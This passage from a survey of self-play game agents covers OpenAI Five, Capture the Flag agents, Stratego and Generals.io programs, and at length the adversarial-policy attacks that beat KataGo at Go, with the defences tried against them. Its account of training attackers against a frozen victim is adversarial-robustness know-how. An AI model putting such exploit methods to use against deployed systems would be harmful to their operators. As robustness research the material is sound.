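- The heroes on each team came at random from the 17 that the agent could play, out of 117 in the full game.
- Heroes started with random changes to their level, gold, armour, speed and other properties.
- Teams bought random variations on the usual items.
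- Roshan, a powerful monster that belongs to neither team, had anything from zero to full health. Early agents always lost to Roshan and learned to stay away, so they would never have found out that it was worth attacking later.
- Each hero had to stay in a randomly chosen part of the map or lose reward. The developers added this rule because the agents liked to move around as a group of five, but a later test suggested that it made little difference.

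A copy of the agent plays differently when it has odd heroes and the wrong items, so these changes produced some new opponents with little extra work. But the same policy still controlled both teams, so the new opponents didn't have different aims or plans.

### Human knowledge without replays

OpenAI's developers put much of what they knew about Dota 2 into the rewards. The agent earned reward for winning, gaining gold and experience, and destroying particular buildings, and it lost reward when a hero died. The developers set these values at the start of the project and later made only minor changes.

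OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's reward, which kept the game zero-sum. Because heroes can earn far more late in a game, it also reduced every reward except the one for winning, multiplying it by 0.6 for every ten minutes played. After half an hour, destroying a tower was worth about a fifth as much as at the start.

A final adjustment shared rewards within the team. If a hero earned ρ and the team's average was m, the hero received

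(1 − τ)ρ + τm.

The developers called τ "team spirit" and raised it from 0.3 to 1 during training, so heroes first learned mostly from the results of their own actions and later only from how the whole team did.

Hand-written rules chose which abilities to improve and which items to buy and keep, and they controlled the courier, a unit that delivers items. Berner and colleagues thank a Dota 2 expert, Michael "Tortedelini" Cohen, for guides and builds. The system used human game data only when it added random items in training, drawing them from what people usually bought for that hero.

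In a small test, the developers removed every reward except the one for winning. The agent needed much more training but still learned to beat a hand-written bot consistently. It reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating system in which a player who is about 8.3 points ahead wins 80% of games. The hand-written bot was rated about 100, and the version that later beat the world champions was rated 254. An agent could therefore reach basic competence without hand-designed rewards, but nobody tested whether it could reach the top level without them.

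AlphaStar without human data did much worse in its own small test, though the games and budgets differ too much for a direct comparison. Rewards for gold and buildings probably gave OpenAI Five some of the same help that replays gave AlphaStar, by guiding an agent that would otherwise have to find a winning plan by chance.

### From losing to professionals to beating them

In August 2018 OpenAI Five won two games against a strong team that included four former or current professionals. It lost the third, for which the audience chose its heroes "adversarially" (OpenAI, 2018). The agent had practised with random line-ups, so it may have lost because the heroes were weak rather than because they were unfamiliar.

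Four days later it beat the professional Team Secret in 17 minutes, then lost the next two games. Later that month it lost both its games at The International, Dota 2's main championship. OpenAI said in *The International 2018 Results* that the system needed more training, bug fixes and the removal of the last hand-written rules.

The rules remained in place, but the extra training made a large difference. From October 2018 to April 2019, the agent won all 12 games that Berner and colleagues list against professional teams, including two against OG, the reigning world champions. OpenAI attributes the improvement since The International to eight times as much computation. It estimates that the final agent had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 and won 99.9% of games against the version from The International. That win rate overstates the final agent's improvement, because both versions played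 under the newer rules that the final agent had trained on. Still, in this case, the agent's progress against its past versions carried over to games against professionals.

As with AlphaStar, critics objected to the interface. Canaan and colleagues point out that the agent received details such as every visible unit's health at once, whereas a person has to click on the units one by one. They also cite the AI researcher Mike Cook, who warned that good team fighting could make the agent look more competent overall than it was, and that it might struggle with tactics it had not met in self-play.

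### Four days of public games

Before the public Arena test, Irpan (2019) predicted that somebody would find a "cheese" strategy, a gimmick that the agent handled badly. He also expected every professional team to look for one, because beating the agent consistently would be excellent publicity.

Between 18 and 21 April, OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It won 7,215, or 99.4%, and lost 42 games to 29 teams.

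The total includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, which OpenAI counted as wins. Players often left when they were losing, and sometimes as soon as they had seen the choice of heroes. A few left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Leaving them all out is probably a little unfair to the agent, since it would have won most of them.

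The teams averaged 2.3 games each, so most could not have studied the agent for long. The first human win came after 459 games, just over six hours after the Arena opened. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand.

One team won ten games in a row, which made up nearly a quarter of the agent's losses. The other 28 winning teams had at most 32 wins between them, so at least 24 of those teams won only once.

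The winners were unusually strong players. GamesBeat reports that 115 people beat the agent, that their average matchmaking rating was 6,500, and that 63% of them held Immortal rank, the highest in the game. It also reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. If that figure pools all their games, the 29 teams played about 175 games in total, or about six each.

The team that won ten games in a row consistently used split-pushing, according to ONE Esports. Split-pushing means that players spread out and attack buildings in different parts of the map instead of meeting the enemy in one large fight. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that two teams seemed to have worked out the best strategy. There is no good evidence that the other winners used the same method, and many may have just played one very good game.

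Split-pushing makes sense against OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues say that the agent relied heavily on large group battles, and that early versions fell far behind when opponents avoided fights. The developers noticed that its heroes tended to stay together and tried to train this out, but the final agent may have kept some of the weakness.

Irpan's prediction was therefore only partly right. Someone found a strategy that worked repeatedly, but split-pushing is a normal way to play and takes five skilled people to do well. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that players had teamed up to catalogue the agent's weaknesses and had found none of the easy exploits that work on hand-written bots. The results support him, since the agent kept winning about 99% of its games throughout the weekend. But four days gave a new strategy little time to spread, and OpenAI then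 retired the agent from competition.

### Thirty agents learning to capture flags

In Capture the Flag, players try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The team with the most captures after five minutes wins. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play a version based on the shooter Quake III Arena. They played in teams of two, on maps that varied from game to game, and learned from the pixels on their screens and the points they scored.

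The researchers trained 30 agents in parallel with a method called population-based training, which works as follows.

1. The system picks one agent at random and then three more, favouring those of similar skill. If the first agent's chance of beating another is x, the other gets a weight of exp(−18(x − ½)²). An evenly matched agent has a weight of 1, and one that the first agent beats 83% of the time has a weight of 0.14.
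2. The four agents split at random into two teams and play. Each therefore gets practice with different teammates as well as different opponents.
3. Each agent learns from its own internal rewards, which give a value to each of 13 events, such as picking up a flag or being tagged. These values start out random in size, though the researchers decided which events were good and which were bad.
4. From time to time, the system compares two agents. If one is clearly weaker, it copies the other's network, rewards and learning settings. The system then makes small random changes to some of the copied values.

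Reinforcement learning trains the agents to earn more of their internal rewards, and the copying favours rewards that lead to wins. An agent that often picks up flags but rarely carries them back to its base will eventually copy a more successful one. During training, the reward for picking up the enemy flag shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled.

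Unlike AlphaStar's league, this population had no exploiters, and its members played only one another's current versions. The copying also makes agents more alike, and Jaderberg and colleagues say that keeping the population diverse was difficult.

An agent that learned by self-play from wins and losses alone made no progress. The best agents with hand-set rewards stopped improving below the level of strong human players, while the full system went well beyond it. The full system also had a better memory, so the gap can't be attributed to the population and its evolving rewards alone.

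### Forty players and two testers

Forty people with experience of first-person games played the agents in a tournament. After two practice games against scripted bots, each person played seven games with random teammates and opponents. The players didn't know which of the others were agents and weren't allowed to communicate.

Pairs of people never beat a pair of agents, and they captured 16 fewer flags per game on average. People beat two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then only 5% of the time. The agents were quicker and more accurate at close range, where 80% of their tags hit, compared with 48% of people's. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents' win rate against scripted bots fell but remained higher than people's.

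DeepMind then gave two professional games testers a much better chance by letting them talk to each other and play the same two agents repeatedly on one complex map, which the agents had never seen in training. After six hours, the testers could win consistently. They had studied and mapped the routes the agents used most, and coordinated their flag runs to avoid them.

In a second test, the map changed every game. The testers won only 25% of these games and drew 6.3%. These percentages match four wins and one draw in 16 games. If the sample was that small, their true win rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 7% to 52%.

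The paper's main text reports only this second result and the twelve hours of practice that preceded it. The success on the fixed map appears only in the supplementary material, so someone who read just the main text would think the testers never found a reliable way to win.

The agents' policies were the same in both tests, so the change of map seems to have protected them, rather than any improvement in their play. On a new map, the testers had five minutes to both learn the agents' routes and win the game.

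### Average results and best results

An average win rate counts each opponent according to how many games they play. If opponent j plays n(j) games against an agent and wins a share w(j) of them, the opponents' average is

Σ n(j)w(j) / Σ n(j).

The best result is the largest w(j), which can be high even when the agent wins nearly all its games. Suppose 990 teams play an agent once each and lose, while one other team plays it ten times and always wins. The agent has won 99% of its games but lost every game against that one team. If another 9,000 new teams then play once each and lose, the agent's win rate rises to 99.9%, but the one team can still beat it just as easily.

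The Arena was a milder version of this. By the Elo formula, OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 890 points over the teams as a whole. Its lead was only about 200 points over the teams that won at least once, and it had no lead over the team that won ten straight games during that streak.

Picking out the winning teams afterwards exaggerates how good they were. If every team had the same 0.6% chance in every game, people would still win about 42 games, so a single win is weak evidence that a team had found a flaw in the agent. Ten wins in a row are much stronger evidence, because at those odds they would happen by luck about once in 10^22 attempts. Even a team as good as the agent would win ten particular games in a row only once in 1,024 tries.

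The testers also did better when the map stayed the same between games. On changing maps, they averaged about −0.44, with a win worth +1 and a loss −1, which gives no evidence that the agents were exploitable there. On the single map, they won consistently, which proved that the same agents could be exploited. Neither group had long to practise, so a team with more practice might have done better against either system.

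## Go: superhuman programs beaten by attacks that people can copy

In 2019 Adam Gleave and other researchers attacked agents that had learned by self-play to compete as simulated humanoid robots. They used adversarial policies, each of which learned to beat one particular victim and could be weak against everyone else. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) explains that an attacker in such contests can often win just by provoking small changes in the victim's movements. But the agents performed below human level, so they may have lost simply because they weren't very good.

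Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available, to test whether a much stronger agent would resist attacks better. KataGo plays far better than any person and learns by self-play without a league.

### Self-play with search, and victim-play

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it.

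KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. The search looks ahead along promising sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions considered per move. After playing games against itself, KataGo adjusts the network so that its move probabilities better match the search results and its estimates of winning better match the game results, which improves later searches.

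Wang and colleagues trained their attacker in much the same way, but against a frozen copy of KataGo. They call this victim-play, and it changes ordinary self-play as follows:

- The attacker learns only from its own moves, because its purpose is to exploit the victim and not to imitate it.
- When the attacker's search reaches the victim's turn, it uses the victim's network to predict the move. The standard version assumes that the victim doesn't search, which is less accurate but much cheaper.
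- The attacker starts with a random network, which would lose every game against KataGo at full strength. It therefore begins against older versions and moves on to stronger ones, and then to victims with more search, as its win rate rises.

The attacker could run any position through the victim's network but couldn't see the network's weights. Timbers and colleagues had used a similar method on their version of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when the victim had 800 visits.

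The first attack on KataGo also resembled theirs. The attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under computer scoring rules. KataGo lost this way in 247 of 250 games without search, and each time it had estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The researchers added a rule against early passing, and the attacker then lost every game. They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness.

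### A ring that KataGo doesn't defend

The new attacker starts by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones, and the attacker then slowly builds a wall around the ring. For most of the game, KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. But KataGo fails to detect the danger and plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the whole ring. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack.

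In one typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move, and a strong human player in its position would also have had a large advantage. The attacker began the inner group at move 20 and the outer wall at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved its ring of stones with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. It played another 109 moves after the position was lost.

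In most of the games that the attacker won, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stayed above 99% for a long time and fell sharply just before the capture, often with only one move to go.

Giving KataGo more search made the attack less reliable but did not stop it:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
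| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since each is based on only 50 games. Searching with ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also had KataGo search five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, this time using a billion visits for each position. It still chose a losing move in all five.

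If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, the attacker's 97.3% win rate means KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

### An attacker that loses to beginners

Wang and colleagues let the public play the attacker for a month on KGS, an online Go server. It played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, which is novice level. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, also beat it. The attacker was at a disadvantage against people because it used KataGo's network to predict their moves, but the researchers doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much.

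The victim, by contrast, was far beyond human level. The estimates in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) imply a rating of about 5,120 for KataGo at 4,096 visits, compared with 3,877 for the highest-rated human on the same scale. By the Elo formula, the best human player would win about one game in 1,300 against it. The attacker wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though it loses to amateurs.

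The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. A strong program can evidently still have a weakness that a much weaker opponent can exploit, even though Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top model suggests that such cycles should be rare among very strong players.

### How people copied the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the cyclic attack without help from a computer. He then won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time.

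He also won after giving the bot three, five and nine extra stones at the start. With nine extra stones, a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent. In separate games, he beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move. Wang and colleagues report that other people have since used the attack against Leela Zero and three more leading programs, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

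The attacking program was less successful than Pelrine against other Go programs. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It still chose its moves as if its opponents would play like KataGo, whereas Pelrine understood the plan and could adapt it to each opponent.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Ordinary play is therefore a poor way to find such flaws, even over several years. Once a program had found this one, though, a person could learn it from game records and use it repeatedly.

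### Adding attack positions to training

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. He later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

This worked against the original attacker. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, a KataGo network from May 2023 beat that attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games, even without search.

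But the researchers could train the attacker too. Tseng and colleagues report that further training against a defended KataGo raised the old attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%. They don't give the amount of search behind the 92%, and the results at higher search budgets are lower:

| KataGo network | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
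| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently to capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input even marks the moves that the rule forbids.

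Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack in February 2024. By May, the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker that makes larger rings. Its training, including all earlier stages, took about 9% as much computation as training the network it beat.

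The defence also made some attacks harder for people to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the elaborate shape that one attacker had learned. He succeeded with the gift attack at one visit but failed at 256 and 512. But with the larger ring, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

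Wu's training used examples of attacks, but no attacker was learning alongside KataGo. Tseng and colleagues tried something closer to training against AlphaStar's exploiters. They started with the original KataGo victim and the original cyclic attacker, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train the victim with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Stop when its win rate levels off.
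2. Freeze the victim and train the attacker against it, continuing from the previous attacker.

With 16 or more visits, each new victim usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier attackers. The final victim was only 107 Elo points weaker than the original at ordinary Go.

The ninth attacker, which the victim had not trained against, still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training took 26% as much computation as the victim's. The original attacker had won 97% at 4,096 visits, and its training had taken about 10%, by the same paper's estimate. The defence therefore made attacks less reliable, and they needed more computation to train.

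The researchers also tested the victim against a new attacker that had never played any of the intermediate victims. Its training started from an early version of the original attacker that could beat KataGo only when KataGo searched very little, and used less than 5% as much computation as the victim's. The new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits, which is enough search for superhuman play, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. A second attacker that had never played the intermediate victims won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

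The final victim was still vulnerable to the outsiders at 512 visits, and the ninth attacker shows that more search wouldn't have solved the problem. A developer who tested the victim only against its first eight attackers would have thought it nearly safe.

### A different kind of network

KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its representation of the board from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

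With enough search, the transformer is estimated to match the best human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. But after further training, the cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat it with a cyclic attack at the same search budget, and he found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack.

The attack took a lot of computation relative to the transformer's own training, because that training had been short. The attacker's further training alone used about 73% as much computation as the transformer's training. Still, even the original attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

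The transformer became vulnerable early in its training, and it lost more often to the original attacker as it grew stronger at ordinary Go. A smaller convolutional network that the researchers trained for comparison showed the same pattern.

The transformer's one loss to a professional shows a different gap in its self-play. Ryan Li used the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence that people had studied closely, and the program misplayed it. Early versions of KataGo had the same problem until Wu added positions from the sequence to KataGo's training. The transformer had trained without those positions, and self-play had not taught it to handle the opening.

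### Why the weakness comes back

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is too narrow. An agent that plays only itself always meets an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way. If both sides think a ring is safe, neither has much reason to attack it, so the mistake rarely loses either of them a game. The transformer result makes the type of network a less likely cause but doesn't prove that self-play is responsible. The researchers acknowledge that the weakness could come from deep learning more generally.

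They also found that the victims generalised badly from one cyclic attack to another. The attackers changed the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. The victims had to learn to stop each version almost separately, whereas a person who knows how to stop one can stop nearly all of them.

In the discussion of *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, the researchers' summary of their work, the commenter gwern suggested another explanation. The capture may come so many moves later that the network doesn't detect the threat, and the search may then explore the dangerous moves too little to find the capture. Wu replied in the same discussion that the 81% attack and the attack on the transformer were still attacks on rings.

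Both explanations are probably partly right. Wang and colleagues found that the capture came on average about 6 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it when KataGo used little search, and about 8 moves after when it used a lot. Against victims that could search more, the attacker had apparently learned to set traps that required looking further ahead to detect.

But distance can't explain everything, because the network also misevaluates the shape itself. Tseng and colleagues constructed a position on an 11×11 board in which Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning, but only 2% after they swapped one stone to break the ring. With 2,048 visits, the program evaluated even the complete ring correctly, so search can correct the mistake, but only if it goes far enough.

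### Whether a broader league would do better

Both teams suggest that training with a population of opponents, as in PSRO, might make Go programs more robust. Wang and colleagues also mention AlphaStar's league as an example.

The nine rounds don't show whether this would work, because each attacker continued from the last and all of them used cyclic attacks. AlphaStar's league had several exploiters and often reset them to keep them varied. An attacker's starting point does seem to matter in Go. The gift attacker began from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, while attackers that started from later versions kept using it.

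The victim may also have had too little training. All nine rounds of defence took 282 days of computation on one graphics processor, or 1.3% of the computation used to train the original victim. In three of the rounds, the new attacker did poorly once its victim had 16 visits or more, so it gave the victim little challenge in the next round. Longer training against better attackers might have taught the victim to recognise more generally when a ring is in danger.

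But the results also give some reason to doubt that a league would be enough. The attacker that won 81% of games used another variation of the cyclic attack, the kind of attack the victim had practised against most. Adding different exploiters would probably help against unfamiliar kinds of attack, such as the gift attack, but it might not help a network that learns each variation separately, unless the league supplied enough variations for the network to learn what they have in common.

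Training many attackers would take a lot of computation. The nine attackers took 5,114 processor-days, 18 times as much as the defence. At that average, a league with 100 separately trained attackers would need about 57,000 processor-days, more than the roughly 41,500 that KataGo's whole training had taken by May 2024. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend looking for ways to find attacks with less computation. They also suggest updating the victim while attackers look for its weaknesses. In all their tests the victim was frozen, so an attacker could practise against it for as long as it needed.

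### Newer attacks and newer networks

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a search for weaknesses that takes less computation. It looks for varied situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an attacker. It also doesn't depend on how the agent works, whereas the attacks on KataGo use a search built around the victim's network. A developer could train the agent on the situations it finds, much as Wu did with cyclic positions. But finding a situation in which an agent fails doesn't show that an opponent could bring it about in a real game.

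*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends adversarial policies from two-player contests to settings with several parties. In one test, victims retrained to resist the attack scored 0.44 under attack and 0.82 otherwise. The paper argues that PATROL, an existing defence, has limited use in these settings because its theory assumes two players with opposed interests.

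KataGo has continued to improve. Two networks from outside contributors were announced on its training site, a stronger one in March 2026 and a larger one in April. The developers have also added experimental support for training transformers, according to the release notes for version 1.16.5, but Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that changing the type of network would not be enough to stop cyclic attacks.

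The announcements of the 2026 networks describe their strength but don't report tests against trained attackers. The site rates each network by its games against a variety of other KataGo networks, partly to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. According to the site, the ratings may still be slightly inflated because no other programs take part. If all the networks misjudge rings in the same way, games among them are unlikely to reveal the mistake.

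## Stratego and Generals.io: top ladder results without a league or human games

KataGo became superhuman through self-play without a league, but people could still learn to beat it. In games with hidden information, self-play can also cycle through strategies without improving. Yet between 2022 and 2026, three agents trained without a league, exploiters or human games reached the top of the human rankings in two hidden-information games. DeepNash and Ataraxos play the board game Stratego, and the third agent plays Generals.io, a simple browser-based real-time strategy game.

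### Hidden pieces and bluffing

In Stratego, each player sets up 40 pieces with their ranks hidden from the opponent. When two pieces meet, both players reveal them, and the weaker piece leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* puts the number of possible arrangements for one player at over 10^33. RMF24's *Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych w kolejnej grze strategicznej* gives 10^66, which is that number squared to account for both players.

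A player who advances only strong pieces soon reveals which ones they are, so good players sometimes advance weak ones too. As in rock-paper-scissors, a good player has to choose somewhat randomly.

### Regularized Nash dynamics

DeepMind trained DeepNash with a method called regularized Nash dynamics, which works as follows.

1. Pick a reference policy ρ, such as the untrained network.
2. Change the reward. Whenever a player with policy π takes action a, subtract η ln [π(a) / ρ(a)] from that player's reward and add the same amount to the opponent's, so the game stays zero-sum. The number η controls the strength of the penalty.
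3. Train by self-play on the changed reward until the policy settles.
4. Make the settled policy the new reference and go back to step 2.

On average, the penalty is η times the KL divergence from the reference policy. AlphaStar's training used a similar penalty, but its reference was a fixed policy that imitated human play. DeepNash's reference is an earlier version of DeepNash and is updated during training.

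Without the penalty, an agent that gradually shifts towards whatever is winning overshoots the equilibrium and keeps circling it. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference, so each swing is smaller than the last and the policy settles at a single point.

The penalty distorts the rewards, so that resting point isn't yet an equilibrium of the real game. Moving the reference gradually removes the distortion. Once the reference is an equilibrium, the policy can't increase its reward by moving away from it.

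The effect is easy to calculate in rock-paper-scissors. The policy settles where π(a) is proportional to ρ(a) exp(u(a)/η), with u(a) the average score of throw a against π. With η = 0.2 and a first reference that throws rock half the time, the policy settles as follows:

| Times settled | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first reference) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
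| 1 | 0.350 | 0.366 | 0.284 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.349 | 0.330 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.329 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 0.005 |

The most common throw still changes from rock to paper to scissors, but the swings get smaller. The latest policy itself approaches equilibrium, unlike in fictitious play, where only the average of past policies does.

The convergence proof assumes that the policy settles in step 3. In Stratego, a neural network can only approximate the settled policy, so the proof doesn't show how exploitable DeepNash is.

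### DeepNash on Gravon

DeepNash won over 97% of its games against each Stratego program it played. Those programs played at amateur level at best, so this result was weak evidence of how DeepNash would do against experts. In April 2022 it played 50 ranked games against people on Gravon, an online Stratego platform, and won 42, or 84%. That placed it third in both the 2022 and the all-time rankings.

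With only 50 games, its true win rate against those opponents could plausibly have been anywhere from 71% to 93%.

DeepMind (2022) wrote that DeepNash is very hard to exploit because its play converges to a Nash equilibrium, and presented its ranking as a sign of this. But a highly ranked agent can still be exploitable. KataGo would top any human ranking, yet a trained attacker beat it almost every time. Two people were still rated above DeepNash, though even an exact equilibrium player could rank below them because it might gain less from weaker opponents.

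### Ataraxos: one learner and a search

In July 2025 a later agent, Ataraxos, beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Samuel Sokota and colleagues describe it in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). Like DeepNash, it learned by playing itself. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that it played 163 million of these games.

Its training uses a policy gradient, a general-purpose method that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. Two penalties hold the policy back. For a single decision, the new policy π′ is the one that maximizes

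Σ π′(a)A(a) − α D(π′ ‖ ρ) − β D(π′ ‖ π),

where A(a) is the estimated advantage of action a over the policy's average result, and D is the KL divergence. The first penalty keeps the policy near a reference ρ. If ρ spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves, this penalty discourages predictable play. The second keeps each update small by holding the new policy near the current one, π. The method is called magnetic mirror descent, because the reference attracts the policy like a magnet.

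Ataraxos also searches before each move, which DeepNash doesn't do. Search is difficult in Stratego because the program doesn't know what position it is searching from. Ataraxos handles this with a second network, the belief network, which estimates what the hidden pieces are:

1. The belief network draws a set of possible positions that fit what Ataraxos has seen.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays on from these positions, with its move network choosing for both sides, and estimates how well the move does.
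3. It makes one more update of the kind above, for this position only.
4. It picks its move at random, using the updated probabilities.

Suppose the network and the reference both give attacking and waiting a probability of one half, and the search finds that attacking is better by 0.2 points. If α + β = 0.2, the probability of attacking rises to 73%. Ataraxos still waits about a quarter of the time, so an opponent can't infer too much from either choice. A search that always played the highest-scoring move would reveal more to the opponent.

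The update can be larger than those in training because it is based on more computation and can't worsen the network's play in other positions. The program sets up its pieces by sampling from a separate network, without search.

Since Ataraxos learned without human games, its estimates of hidden pieces presumably reflect how it would place and move them itself. Those estimates might be wrong against a person who arranged the pieces very differently. The results against people suggest this wasn't a serious problem, at least with strong players.

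### Twenty games against a champion

Ataraxos won 15 of its 20 games against Niemeijer, drew four and lost one. That score corresponds to an Elo lead of about 300 points. Ataraxos also won 39 games and lost two against top players at the world championship, according to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026).

The match lasted three weeks, so Niemeijer had time between games to look for weaknesses in the agent. This made it a harder test than DeepNash's ladder games and closer to ROA-Star's matches, where the agent's win rate fell as the professionals learned to play against it. Niemeijer's score was too low to suggest an exploitable weakness. But one person could have missed a weakness in 20 games, since strong Go players missed KataGo's flaw for years.

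Training Ataraxos took a week on 16 graphics processors, plus four days on four more for the belief network, and cost less than $8,000 at 2025 rental prices. DeepNash trained for two to three months on 1,024 nodes of Google's specialised chips. Ataraxos's developers estimate that DeepNash's training would cost $3 million to $4.5 million today, hundreds of times as much. Both figures are for a single training run and exclude earlier experiments.

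Infobae also reports that the method beat three world champions at Barrage Stratego, a faster version with fewer pieces. RMF24 reports that the method, with small changes, also did well at the card games Hanabi and Dou dizhu.

### The first Generals.io agent: replays, shaping and a small pool

Generals.io has simpler rules than StarCraft II, but players face similar decisions about when to expand and when to attack. Each player starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and wins by capturing the other player's general. Generals and captured castles each produce one unit every second turn, and every 50 turns each cell a player owns gains one unit. Players see only their own cells and the ones next to them, but a scoreboard shows each side's total land and army. A turn lasts half a second, and both players move at the same time.

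Matej Straka's first agent for this game used most of the methods that AlphaStar had relied on. In his account of the project, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, he describes how its ladder rank rose in three stages:

| Training | Approximate rank |
|---|---|
| Imitation of 16,320 games by strong players | Top 150 |
| Then self-play | Top 100 |
| Then shaped rewards and a pool of three past versions | Top 25 |

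After the second stage, the agent did little except gather its army and attack. Such attacks were unexpectedly effective against people, though opponents who held them off and gradually pulled ahead could defeat the agent. Straka thinks the plan worked well enough that the agent became less likely to try slower ones.

The shaped reward credited the agent for having more land, army and castles than its opponent. The agent now expanded much better and sometimes captured castles. It played against a version drawn at random from a pool of three past versions, and when it won more than 60% of its games against them, a new copy of the agent replaced the oldest. Straka believes that most of the improvement came from the shaping and little from the pool.

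The finished agent won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, the best hand-written bot, but only about 10% of its games against the very best human players. Beating the bot was therefore a poor sign that the agent could beat top humans.

### The second agent: self-play on wins and losses

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) describe a second agent, trained without the replays, the shaped reward or the pool. The current version of one network plays both sides and gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A small bonus for unpredictable moves keeps it from settling too early on a narrow strategy.

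The agent still needed help to get started. On a full-sized map, a network that moves at random hardly ever captures the enemy general, so it gets almost no wins to learn from. The researchers began training with the generals only 2 to 6 cells apart. They moved them farther apart each time the agent won at least 60% of 512 test games against a player that moved at random, until the distance reached the normal 17 cells or more.

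The network also has a hand-designed memory that records, for example, where it last saw enemy units and whether it has found the enemy general. So the training used human knowledge of the game, even though it used no human games.

For deployment, the researchers used a running average of the network's weights. If θ stands for the current weights and θ̄ for the average, each training iteration changes the average to

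θ̄ ← 0.999 θ̄ + 0.001 θ.

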